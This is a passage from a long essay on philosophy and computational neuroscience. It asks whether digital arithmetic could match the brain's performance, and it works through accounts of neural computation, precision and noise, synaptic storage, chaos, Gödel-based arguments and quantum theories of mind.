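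A brain that worked like this would be a computer in a wide sense, and FLOPs might not match it. Theorists have also studied neural networks with infinitely precise weights, which raise the same possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no evidence that any physical system can measure or prepare a quantity with unlimited precision, and it notes that real analog computers don't need to. Even if a brain could, FLOPs would fall short only on tasks with no limit on input length, because some enormous table would contain the right outputs for any bounded task. The example therefore gives no reason to doubt the replication claim, though it is a reason not to defend that claim by saying that brains compute.

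If the brain is a digital computer in the ordinary sense, following an algorithm through a finite number of discrete steps each second, then a fast enough computer with enough memory can run the same algorithm at least as fast. This version of the claim that the brain is a computer does imply that a computer could match the brain's task performance. The two claims are independent only when "computes" has a broader meaning, as it does for most people who now defend the view that the brain computes.

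### What would make a brain a computer

The digital version goes back at least to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts noticed that a neuron seems either to fire or not to fire, so one could write 1 for a spike and 0 for no spike. With some simplifications, they showed that circuits of such neurons can perform the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. According to Colombo and Piccinini, McCulloch and Pitts were the first to link Turing machines explicitly to the study of the mind, and McCulloch later said that they had treated the brain as a Turing machine.

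#### Piccinini: computing as a biological function

Piccinini defends a much broader notion of computation, known as the mechanistic account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a computing system on this account as a mechanism with organised parts, one of whose functions is to process something according to rules. The rules must depend only on features that could exist in many different materials, such as a pattern of timing, which voltages, gears or flowing water could all carry. Digestion is not a computation, because it depends on the particular chemistry of food and enzymes. Rocks and hurricanes are not computing systems, because their parts have no functions. The account also allows for errors. If a computer breaks down and gives the wrong sum, it has failed to do what it is for, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other function.

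Piccinini and the neuroscientist Sonya Bahar argue in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013) that brains meet this standard, but that neural computation is neither digital nor analog. Digital computation requires strings of digits, and analog computation requires continuous signals. A train of spikes can vary by degrees, as a continuous signal can, but it is made up of separate spikes. They conclude that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation that needs its own mathematical theory. Piccinini restated the view in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), where he says that the rules of neural computation depend on features such as the frequency and timing of signals.

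In *Some neural networks compute, others don't*, Piccinini (2008) argued that brains may well be among the neural networks that do not compute, in the sense of "compute" used by computer scientists and logicians. The later paper uses the word in a more generic sense, so he can say there that the brain computes without having revised his view of any facts about neurons.

The mechanistic account does not settle whether arithmetic could match the brain's task performance. A program can store the time of each spike as a floating-point number whether or not the spikes are digits. If neural computation needs a new mathematical theory, scientists must develop it to explain neural computation, but a modeller who only wants the right outputs may not need it. Piccinini's doubts about simulation concern the general claim that computers can approximate every physical system, and would also apply to a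 system that did not compute.

#### Maley: a literal analog computer

*How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (Maley, 2022) defines a computing device as one whose parts represent something and whose mechanism responds to and changes only the physical property that does the representing. A digital computer might represent the number 86 with eight circuit elements, each at zero or five volts, following the binary form 01010110. An electronic analog computer might use one element at 86 volts. Changing the voltages can be part of a computation in either machine, but warming the circuits cannot, because their temperature does not represent anything.

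Maley reaches this definition by looking at what people called computing before electronic machines existed. Turing modelled his imaginary machine on human clerks working with digits, but those clerks also used slide rules, which represent numbers as lengths. A definition based only on Turing machines excludes slide rules but includes door locks and lifts, which pass through discrete states according to rules but do not represent anything.

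Maley's example from biology is a moth that bats hunt by sound. An organ in the moth's body fires faster as the bat's call gets louder. At low firing rates the moth turns away from the sound, and at high rates it makes erratic movements or folds its wings. The firing rate represents how close the bat is, and the moth's nervous system uses the rate to select a response, so Maley counts this as computation. He thinks it is probably analog, because one magnitude stands for another.

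Piccinini and Bahar say that neural computation is not analog. Much of their apparent disagreement with Maley comes from how each side defines "analog". Piccinini and Bahar require an analog signal to be continuous, and both sides agree that a train of spikes is not. Maley allows analog representations to vary in steps, as long as a larger quantity represents a larger quantity.

Maley discusses replication only briefly, in a footnote. He writes that digital computers can approximate analog computations, and that because they only approximate them, they are doing something fundamentally different. So in his view, an analog computer is not digital just because arithmetic can come close to its results. He does not say how close an approximation of the brain would have to be, or how much arithmetic it would take.

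The philosopher Oron Shagrir also ties computation to representation. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, he holds that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states have meaning, and that stomachs and hurricanes do not compute because their states have none. The hard part for both philosophers is saying when a state really represents something and when we merely read a meaning into it.

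A circuit in the fly's brain gives one of the clearest cases so far. A fly in a crosswind may face one way while it drifts another, so to know where it is going it must combine the direction it faces with the direction in which it is moving relative to its body. The neuroscientist Michael Halassa describes how it does so. Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, explains that groups of the fly's neurons carry a wave of activity. The position of the peak represents a direction, and the height of the wave represents the size of the movement. When two such waves add together they make a third. For two waves of equal height with peaks at 45° and 135°,

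cos(x − 45°) + cos(x − 135°) = √2 × cos(x − 90°)

so the new wave peaks at 90°, halfway between them. In 2022 Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon showed that part of the fly's brain adds four waves in this way, and that the sum peaks at the fly's direction of travel relative to the outside world. For the sum to come out right, the wiring has to shift each wave by a particular amount. A map of the fly's synapses showed the shifts that the model predicted.

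Halassa notes that a mathematical description alone would prove little, since rivers and pendulums can also be described mathematically. He is persuaded because other circuits use the signal according to what it represents, and because disrupting this region of the brain impairs navigation while leaving other functions intact. He concludes that brains compute in the broad sense, though in a very different way from a laptop. Such evidence can also help someone trying to match the brain's performance. Once researchers know that a circuit adds four arrows, they can write a program that adds four pairs of numbers instead of simulating the neurons.

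#### Brette: no program, no computer

In *Brains as Computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette rejects the comparison between brains and computers. He defines a computer as something that can be programmed, meaning that someone can give it explicit instructions that fix its behaviour in advance. For a brain to be a computer, it would have to contain programs that could be changed at will. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed this because he was a dualist who thought that the mind programs the brain. Without a separate mind, Brette finds no plausible programmer. Evolution selects among random changes and does not write instructions. The brain does not program itself when it learns either, because its synapses change according to particular biological processes, so a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

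In his 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*, Brette argues that the division of the brain into a program (the synaptic weights) and hardware (everything else) exists only in models. A modeller holds the weights fixed while the simulated neurons are active and changes them between runs, but in a living brain the weights change by the same kind of lawful process as everything else. In a talk the same year, *Brains beyond computers*, Brette extended the criticism to the concepts of information and prediction, which he also considers badly suited to the study of living things.

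Separately, Brette argues that many orderly processes, such as the motion of the planets, are not algorithms, because an algorithm is a procedure that breaks down into a finite set of elementary operations. He says the same about the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard equations for how ion channels produce a spike. A program can solve those equations step by step, but the voltage across a real membrane does not change in the program's steps.

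Maley objects that Brette's requirement of a program mistakes a feature of digital computers for a feature of all computers, since an analog device can compute without software. In 2022 Brette allowed that an educated person who carries out a multiplication procedure is trivially a computer, but in his 2026 book he writes that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer in any literal sense, because neither is programmable. Yet a person can follow written instructions from someone else, which appears to be what his definition requires.

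Most of his argument does not dispute the possibility of replication. He even grants, in his remark about the Hodgkin–Huxley model, that a program can simulate a process that is not an algorithm. But in one sentence of the 2022 paper, he says it is "not so obvious" that algorithms can capture all of behaviour, and cites Hubert Dreyfus. That doubt about replication does not follow from his point that brains lack programs, since a hurricane also lacks a program and can still be simulated.

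#### A dispute about a word?

Brette was partly responding to Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who argued in 2022 that scientists should stop debating whether the brain is a computer because the question is semantic. They use what they take to be computer scientists' definition of a computer, which is physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function. A person with enough paper, time and patience could follow any program, so on that definition the brain is literally a computer. If "computer" means a manufactured device that works through stored instructions one at a time, the brain obviously isn't one.

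Brette answers that the phrase "in theory" hides the difficulty. A heap of electronic components could also, in theory, compute any computable function if someone assembled it in the right way, but nobody calls the heap a computer. Maley thinks the definition is also too narrow, because many analog computers can do only one kind of calculation.

They are right that some of the dispute is verbal, as Piccinini's two answers show. But experiments can help to answer other parts of it, such as whether a moth's firing rate represents the distance of a bat and whether the fly's wiring adds waves. We learn something about how nervous systems work from the results, whether or not we call those systems computers.

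Richards and Lillicrap's definition also requires that a brain can do whatever a computer can do, given time, whereas the replication claim requires that a computer can do whatever a brain can do. A brain that could also do something uncomputable would meet their definition, but arithmetic could not replicate that ability.

### Where the authors stand

The two questions give four combinations. The table includes only people whose stated views settle both.

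| | Arithmetic could match the brain | Arithmetic could not match the brain |
|---|---|---|
| The brain computes | McCulloch and Pitts (digital); Maley (probably analog) | Nobody discussed here; a brain that used infinitely precise quantities would belong in this cell |
| The brain does not compute | Searle; Gubrud (who denies only that it is a digital computer) | Roger Penrose |

Some of these placements need qualification. McCulloch and Pitts belong on the left because a digital computer can imitate any Turing machine, not because they made a forecast about AI. Maley's footnote concerns analog computation in general. Searle would object to a flat statement that the brain does not compute, but he says that visual systems, considered in themselves, compute no more than nails do when hammered into wood. Penrose is the only one in the table who rejects the replication claim. He believes that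 the brain uses physical processes no algorithm can reproduce.

Piccinini, Shagrir, Halassa, and Richards and Lillicrap all say that the brain computes in some sense, but the arguments described here do not commit them to a view on whether a machine could match human performance. Brette says that the brain is not a computer and only hints at doubts that a machine could match human performance. Most of these writers' views on brains and computers are therefore almost no guide to whether they expect such a machine.

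### Matched performance without consciousness

In the Chinese Room thought experiment, Searle supposes that a program produces answers as good as a Chinese speaker's, and asks whether anything in the room understands them. He grants the program's performance in order to argue that performance is not enough for understanding. The thought experiment is sometimes mistaken for an argument that computers could never do what people do.

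He makes a similar point about vision. When a car comes towards you, light sets off electrical and chemical reactions that end in a visual experience. A computer model of vision takes in the same scene and prints the sentence "There is a car coming toward me". He thinks people confuse this output with the experience because they use the same sentence to report the experience. In his view, a computer can model how an experience is produced, just as it can model digestion, but the models don't produce actual experiences or digestion.

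The replication claim, however, covers only tasks where the output is all that matters. An editor can use a good review no matter what produced it, whereas a simulated stomach cannot digest food. Someone can therefore accept the whole claim and still agree with Searle that the machine would not understand or feel anything.

The same goes for any theory on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of or how its parts are physically connected. Such a theory may imply that a computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would have no experiences. To object to the replication claim, its defenders would also have to argue that experience changes what the brain does, and that no equations a computer can solve would capture the change. Searle did not argue this. He thought that brain processes cause consciousness and that a digital computer could simulate those processes.

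## Whether continuous signals, noise and chaos defeat finite precision

Voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary continuously, but a digital computer stores each quantity with a fixed number of digits. The brain is also noisy, since synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. It may be chaotic too, meaning a tiny difference in its state can grow into a large one. Some critics conclude that a machine with finite precision could never do what a brain does.

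### Turing's reply about continuity

Turing (1950) considered this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the Turing test. In the test, which he called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing classed digital computers as discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. He wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, so it might seem that no discrete machine could mimic a nervous system.

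He replied that the interrogator could not take advantage of this difference. His example was a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuously varying quantities and therefore gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what an analyser would print when asked for pi, which is about 3.1416. But it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among nearby values:

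| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average 3.1406, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. An interrogator who asked repeatedly would see the kind of scatter that a slightly inaccurate analog machine produces.

Turing added that, strictly speaking, discrete-state machines do not exist, because "everything really moves continuously". A light switch passes through intermediate positions, but for most purposes we can ignore them. Likewise, small variations in a voltage in a digital circuit do not change which digit it represents.

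Imitating the analyser is easier than imitating a brain, because we already know what the analyser is meant to calculate and roughly how large its errors are. Turing also assumed that the task doesn't depend on the digits the computer leaves out, but mathematicians have since described machines for which this is false.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag studied networks with a fixed number of simple units and connections that loop back. As in Cybenko's networks, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, but here the inputs include the other units' values from the previous step. The unit's new value is this total, except that totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and eventually answers yes or no.

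If all the weights are ratios of whole numbers, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers, including ones with infinitely many digits, the networks can answer any yes-or-no question about strings, even one that no Turing machine can answer, in time that grows exponentially with the length of the string. They can still answer some of these uncomputable questions when the time may grow only as a fixed power of the length.

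A single suitable irrational weight is enough to give a network this extra power. For strings of any given length, some circuit of logic gates gives all the right answers. Siegelmann and Sontag write out the circuits for lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on as one endless sequence of digits, which they use as a weight in a network of roughly 1,000 units. The network reads along the digits until it finds the circuit for the length of the string it has received, then simulates it. The extra power comes from storing infinite information in one number, as with the constant whose digits record which Turing machines stop.

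The same paper also gives a reason not to use this result against the replication claim. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated how many of the digits can affect the answer within T steps. Each step multiplies an error by at most some factor k, which depends on the number of units and the size of the weights, so after T steps an initial error ε has grown to at most about k^T × ε. The final answer is either 0 or 1, so it is correct as long as the error stays below 1/4, which requires roughly T × log₂k binary digits. With that many digits, a rounded network gives exactly the same answers as the original for T steps.

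The tasks in the replication claim have deadlines, so a finite number of digits would be enough even for a brain that worked like this, though that number could be very large. If the network took 1,000 steps a second and errors could double at every step, an hour-long task would need 3.6 million binary digits for each quantity, as many significant digits as 150,000 ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers hold. This is the worst case, in which the outcome might depend on any of those digits. Noise makes that very unlikely in a physical system.

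### What noise does to the extra power

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, published in full in 1998, proved that noise of any size removes the extra power. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The system works in discrete time steps.
- A fixed number of quantities describes its state, and each of them stays within limits.
- Noise disturbs the state at every step, and the probabilities of the possible disturbances vary smoothly, except perhaps at boundaries between a few regions.
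- The system's yes-or-no answer is correct with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin, for every input.

Such a system can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. This holds even if its weights are exact real numbers and it has unlimited time. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) points out that limiting the precision of the units' values also reduces a network to a finite automaton.

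A finite automaton can still be extremely capable. Any real computer is one, because its memory is limited, and Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Maass and Orponen's theorem includes noisy digital computation as a special case, so noise puts brains and laptops in the same class.

Brains fit most of the assumptions fairly well. They have no discrete time steps, but the theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons. For these networks, Maass and Orponen divide time into windows of, for example, 30 milliseconds and record exactly when each neuron fires within each window. A brain that keeps growing new synapses fits the assumptions less well, though the size of the skull limits the number of synapses. The theorem is about yes-or-no answers, so it does not directly cover a task such as writing a review.

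In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* (journal version 1999), Maass and Sontag reached a more drastic conclusion from a stronger assumption about noise. They considered noise that can move the state a long way in one step, such as Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and is occasionally very large. They again assumed a limited range of states and a fixed margin of reliability. For long enough inputs, such a network's answer can depend only on the last r symbols, for some fixed r, so the network cannot reliably tell even whether a string began with 0.

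At every step there is some probability, c, that noise in effect replaces the network's state with a random one, erasing everything it has stored. The chance that a memory survives r steps is therefore at most (1 − c)^r. To recognize strings that begin with 0 with 90 percent reliability, a network must accept them at least 90 percent of the time and accept strings that begin with 1 at most 10 percent of the time. This gap of 80 percentage points requires the memory of the first symbol to survive at least 80 percent of the time. If c is 0.01, the chance of survival falls below 80 percent after 23 steps, and the network can no longer be 90 percent reliable.

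The theorem concerns strings of unlimited length and puts no practical limit on a large brain's memory, so it is consistent with people remembering how a long list began. The constant c is the chance of losing the whole state at once. If 1,000 units had independent noise and each had an even chance of losing its value, c would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the forgetting that the theorem guarantees would take far longer than the age of the universe. Maass and Sontag also showed that a network without loops can be made as reliable as one likes by giving it weights so large that the signals far exceed the noise.

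Noise therefore makes it less likely that a brain does something arithmetic cannot. If a brain performs a task well although noise constantly disturbs its voltages, the digits of those voltages far below the noise can hardly matter to the task, and a simulation can usually drop them. Rounding errors are not random, however, and can occasionally add up in one direction where noise would have averaged out. If the randomness itself is useful, a program can draw random numbers, as Turing's imitation of the analyser does, though this takes some extra operations.

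### How precise synapses are

One of the few direct measurements of precision in the brain is of synapse size. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) examined electron-microscope images of brain tissue from three adult rats. The tissue came from the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, where many synapses sit on spines, small bulges on a dendrite. The size of a spine's head is closely related to the strength of its synapse. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have had the same history of spikes, so if learning set synaptic strength perfectly, their spine heads would be the same size.

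In 17 such pairs the spine heads were nearly identical. The typical variation within a pair, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 8.3 percent. The largest spine heads in the sample had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then asked how many sizes would fit into this range if an ideal observer had to assign a spine to the right one of two neighbouring sizes 69 percent of the time, a common standard in research on perception. By this standard each size has to be about 17 percent larger than the one before, so the number of sizes is

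log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

Since 2⁴·⁷ is about 26, each synapse can store about 4.7 bits.

A standard 16-bit floating-point number is much more precise. It has 11 significant binary digits, or about three decimal ones, and rounding changes a value by at most about 0.05 percent. It can take about 6,000 values between 1 and 60, compared with the synapse's 26. Even bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format common in AI, has about 750 values in that range. Either format is more than precise enough to record the size of one of these synapses.

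But 26 is a minimum, and synapses could be more precise than that. Measurement errors may have made the pairs look less alike than they were, and the sample was small. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) later used a different method on the same region in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* and found 24 sizes, give or take about 5, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. They caution that the upper figure may not apply to synapses outside their sample. They also note that a synapse's strength depends on several variables, such as how likely it is to release neurotransmitter and how its response changes during a burst of spikes. A model that tracked these separately would need more than one number per synapse.

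The measurement is of a synapse's long-term storage, and a single spike conveys far less. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it would take for the variability caused by random neurotransmitter release to average down to 8.3 percent. A synapse that responds to half of all spikes needs 145 spikes, and one that responds to a tenth needs 1,306, which would take almost 22 minutes at one spike per second.

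Other parts of a simulation may need more precision than the weights. In the standard 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format has no room for the extra digit. A program that adds up thousands of synaptic inputs may therefore need 32 bits for the running total even if 5 bits are enough for each weight. Learning raises a similar problem, because rounding erases any change too small to reach the next available value. However, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that synapses with a few discrete levels store about as much as continuous ones, as long as each neuron has fewer than a certain number of synapses, a number comparable to those found in biology.

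### Chaos and the loss of an exact copy

Errors shrink at every step in the earlier leaky neuron example, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially, so even a very small rounding error eventually matters. Turing's example was that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

Suppose the errors in some brain circuit double every 10 milliseconds. After t milliseconds, an initial error has grown to

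error(t) = error(0) × 2^(t/10)

A membrane potential near −70 millivolts, stored as a 32-bit number, starts with an error of up to about 0.000004 millivolts. The error doubles every 10 milliseconds, so it reaches 0.004 millivolts after 100 milliseconds and passes 1 millivolt after 180, enough to make some neurons fire when they otherwise would not. A 64-bit number has 29 more binary digits of precision, which keep the simulation accurate for only another 0.29 seconds. Following the circuit accurately for an hour would take about 360,000 extra digits.

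In practice, nobody could use a simulation to predict exactly what a particular chaotic brain will do in an hour. More digits would not help, because nobody can measure the brain's starting state that precisely, and because random noise inside the brain disturbs it far more than rounding disturbs the simulation. This noise would also make a perfect biological duplicate of the brain diverge from the original.

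None of the tasks in the replication claim requires this kind of copy, because each accepts many different outputs. A simulated reviewer has to reproduce whatever makes the original's reviews good. If the original writes good reviews reliably from day to day, their quality cannot depend on the exact course of events.

Rounding can still make a simulation wrong if it changes the kind of behaviour the system produces. For example, a simple chaotic system takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part and repeats. For almost every starting number, the exact sequence keeps moving over the whole range forever. A computer that stores the starting number with 24 binary digits after the point loses one digit at each doubling, so after 24 steps it reaches 0 and stays there. Adding a tiny random number at each step prevents this by supplying new digits, much as noise does in a physical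 system.

Noise also makes a system's long-run behaviour easier to calculate. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), some systems without noise can imitate Turing machines, which can make their long-term behaviour uncomputable. With a small amount of noise, a computer can calculate how much of the time the system spends in each part of its range. These statistics are usually more relevant to matching performance than the system's exact path.

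### Clocks, parallelism and bodies

Carlsmith lists other differences that people cite against comparing brains with computers: the brain has no standard clock, does many things at once, stores memories differently and is part of a body. Most of these affect how much computation a simulation would need, not whether one is possible.

The brain has no clock, so neurons can fire at any moment. A program can allow for this by taking shorter time steps, which require more arithmetic, as in the leaky neuron example, or by computing only when a spike occurs.

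Parallelism matters because the machine has to finish its work in time. One processor can do the work of many neurons by taking them in turn, if it completes each round fast enough. Turing thought computers had speed to spare, because the parts of 1950s machines that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster. But a brain has tens of billions of neurons, so a machine that imitated them would also need many processors, which would have to exchange data. The brain stores long-term memories where it uses them, while a conventional computer keeps moving data between memory and processor. Carlsmith's estimates leave out this overhead.

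Catching a ball depends on constant feedback from eyes and muscles. If a simulated body has to supply that feedback, simulating the body adds to the arithmetic required. A body may also help a system learn, which affects whether people could train such a system. Turing, however, did not think legs or eyes essential for education. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

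### Processes that are cheap for a brain and expensive in arithmetic

Some continuous processes, such as the diffusion of neurotransmitter at a synapse, use almost none of the brain's resources but take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate. A program might divide a cube of fluid one micrometre across into a million cells, each 10 nanometres wide, and repeatedly update the concentration in every cell. If the molecules diffuse at 0.3 square micrometres per millisecond, the simplest method needs about 18 million steps for each second of diffusion. At 10 FLOPs per cell per step, this comes to roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about as much as two V100 processors can do. Halving the width of the cells would multiply the arithmetic by 32, because it would require eight times as many cells and four times as many steps.

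A modeller rarely needs all this detail. If only the strength of the receiving neuron's response matters, a curve that rises and then decays can replace the million cells, using a few FLOPs per spike. This simplification fails if the task depends on exactly where the molecules go. An objection based on continuity is therefore most convincing when it rests on a particular process that affects task performance and can't be replaced by a calculation that needs far fewer FLOPs.

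The mathematical results do not rule out such a process, but they do put some limits on how bad the problem could be. For networks of a fixed size, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a digital circuit can match T steps using a number of gates proportional to at most T³, even if the weights are exact real numbers. This growth is not exponential, but for a million steps T³ is already 10¹⁸. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* describes a proposed principle about memory, which mathematicians have proved for several kinds of noisy system. According to this principle, if a physical system can carry s bits of information from one moment to the next, a computer whose memory is some fixed power of s can solve any problem the system can, though it might take exponentially longer.

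Noise also limits how much a brain can gain from continuous processes. In the calculation by Bartol and colleagues, halving the variation in a synapse's average effect takes four times as many spikes, whereas a digital number becomes twice as precise with one more binary digit. The brain's advantage is therefore likely to be greatest where a rough result is enough. But even a rough result can take a lot of computation to simulate if it depends on many interacting parts.

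If task performance did depend on a process of this kind, the replication claim could still be true, but F might be so large that nobody could afford a machine that fast. Engineers might then build analog hardware that uses the physical process directly, much as Chalmers suggested for quantum processes. In *The general aspects of noise in analogue hardware deep neural networks*, Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021) argue that further large gains in the speed and energy efficiency of neural networks will require fully parallel analog hardware, but warn that noise could build up as signals pass through it and make it useless.

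## Arguments that human abilities are beyond computation

Some critics deny that arithmetic could match human abilities, drawing on logic, quantum physics, philosophy and the theory of complex systems. Their conclusions differ in strength. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they involve. A sceptic may mean that no program could do what people do, that such a program would take far too long to run, or that no machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Only the first of these contradicts the replication claim. The second affects the size of F, and the third concerns findability. Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many arguments that seem to be about what is possible at all are really about learning.

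### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic. He showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. The system would then be inconsistent. So a consistent system contains no proof of G, which means G is true.

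The philosopher John Lucas used this result against the idea that minds are machines in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that a program could match a human mathematician. The arithmetical statements it would ever assert as proved are the theorems of some formal system, S.
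2. If S is consistent, there is a true statement G that S cannot prove, so the program never asserts it.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning about S and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the program cannot, whichever program we choose.

Most critics reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can usually prove that conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that to assert G outright, the mathematician must also know that S is consistent. But S is supposed to contain everything the mathematician would accept, so the mathematician would have to know that their own mathematical judgement never leads to a contradiction. Experts have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell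 told him that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes when they find them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5. Penrose limited the argument to statements that mathematicians regard as unassailable after careful checking. These replies make it plausible that careful mathematicians are consistent, but step 3 requires them to know that S is consistent. If the program simulates a brain, its description might run to trillions of numbers, and nobody could tell by reading it that everything the program would ever output is consistent. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that a mathematician might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

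A program can also follow its instructions perfectly and still print false mathematics. Gödel's theorem does not rule out a simulation of a fallible mathematician that calculates the voltages in the mathematician's neurons correctly and sometimes makes a false mathematical claim, as the mathematician would.

Savelyev's more recent version of the argument, *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018), uses a weaker kind of Gödel statement to avoid some of the logical objections to Lucas and Penrose. He concludes that at least some people cannot be both computable and sound, in a particular sense of "sound". Someone who thinks that people are computable can accept this and deny that those people are sound. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve.

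The theorem also concerns everything a system could ever prove, with no limit on time or proof length, whereas the tasks in the replication claim have deadlines. Contestants can solve Putnam problems without proving that their own reasoning is consistent.

#### Penrose's four positions

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose distinguished four views of how computation relates to conscious awareness, which he labelled A to D.

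| Position | Could a computer simulate the brain's physical activity? | What produces awareness? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Carrying out the right computation |
| B | Yes | The brain's physical activity, which a simulation would not reproduce |
| C | No | Physical activity that no computation can properly simulate |
| D | Left open | Something that no science can explain |

B and C are easy to confuse because people who hold either view deny that running a program is enough to produce awareness. On B, which is Searle's view, a computer could behave exactly as a person does without being aware of anything, which is compatible with the replication claim. Penrose holds C, and thinks that the behaviour of a computer imitating a person would eventually reveal that it was not one. He needs the argument from Gödel to justify choosing C over B, because doubts about whether a machine could be aware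 are no reason to expect it to behave differently from a person.

### Quantum processes in the brain

If the brain does something that no computer can simulate, some physical process must be responsible. Penrose looked for one in quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places. When someone measures its position, they find it in only one place, and the standard theory treats the outcome as random. Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse into a single state, and that the resulting state is neither random nor computable. This would be new physics, and Savelyev notes that Penrose treats the non-computability of intelligence as evidence for it.

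Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Superpositions across many microtubules would last perhaps 25 milliseconds, then collapse together and influence which neurons fire.

The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999) that superpositions in the brain would last far less than 25 milliseconds. Disturbances such as collisions with surrounding molecules quickly make a superposition behave like an ordinary random mixture, a process called decoherence. Engineers shield quantum computers heavily to slow it down, and Topper points out that the brain has no such shielding. Tegmark estimated that decoherence would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule, and 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. Twenty-five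 milliseconds is 250 billion times his estimate for a microtubule.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different kind of superposition from the one in the theory. After correcting for this, they calculated that the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is much longer than Tegmark's estimate but still at least 250 times too short for the theory. They suggested that ordered water around the microtubules, a surrounding layer of ions, or some natural form of error correction might make it last long enough.

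Even if superpositions in the brain lasted long enough, this would not show that the brain is beyond computation. A conventional computer can solve the equations of standard quantum mechanics step by step and use random numbers to choose the outcomes of measurements. But describing a general superposition of n parts with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is about a billion for 30 parts and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If human abilities depended on such large superpositions, F could still be finite, but no one could build the machine. Topper, drawing on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, says that certain quantum algorithms are the only known case in which a physical system is exponentially harder to simulate on a digital computer.

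Quantum mechanics affects the brain in a more ordinary way by governing the chemistry of every protein. A modeller can usually account for this with little computation. If quantum effects change how often an ion channel opens, for example, the modeller can measure the rate and enter it in the program as a number.

*Benchmarking the human brain against computational architectures* (van Valkenhoef, Schuman and Walther, 2023) reports an experiment that looked for signs of quantum computation in people's behaviour. Its 94 participants searched for a small smiley face hidden among random black and white dots, on backgrounds ranging from 20 × 20 to 565 × 565 dots. If a background is n dots wide, checking every position takes time proportional to n², while a well-known quantum search method takes time proportional to n. The slowest participants' times grew roughly as n², and the fastest participants'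 times grew roughly as n, as they would with the quantum method. But a model made of ordinary artificial neurons, which examined a small patch of the picture at a time and made random errors, produced similar times. People's speed at this task is therefore not evidence of quantum processes in the brain, though the experiment does not rule them out.

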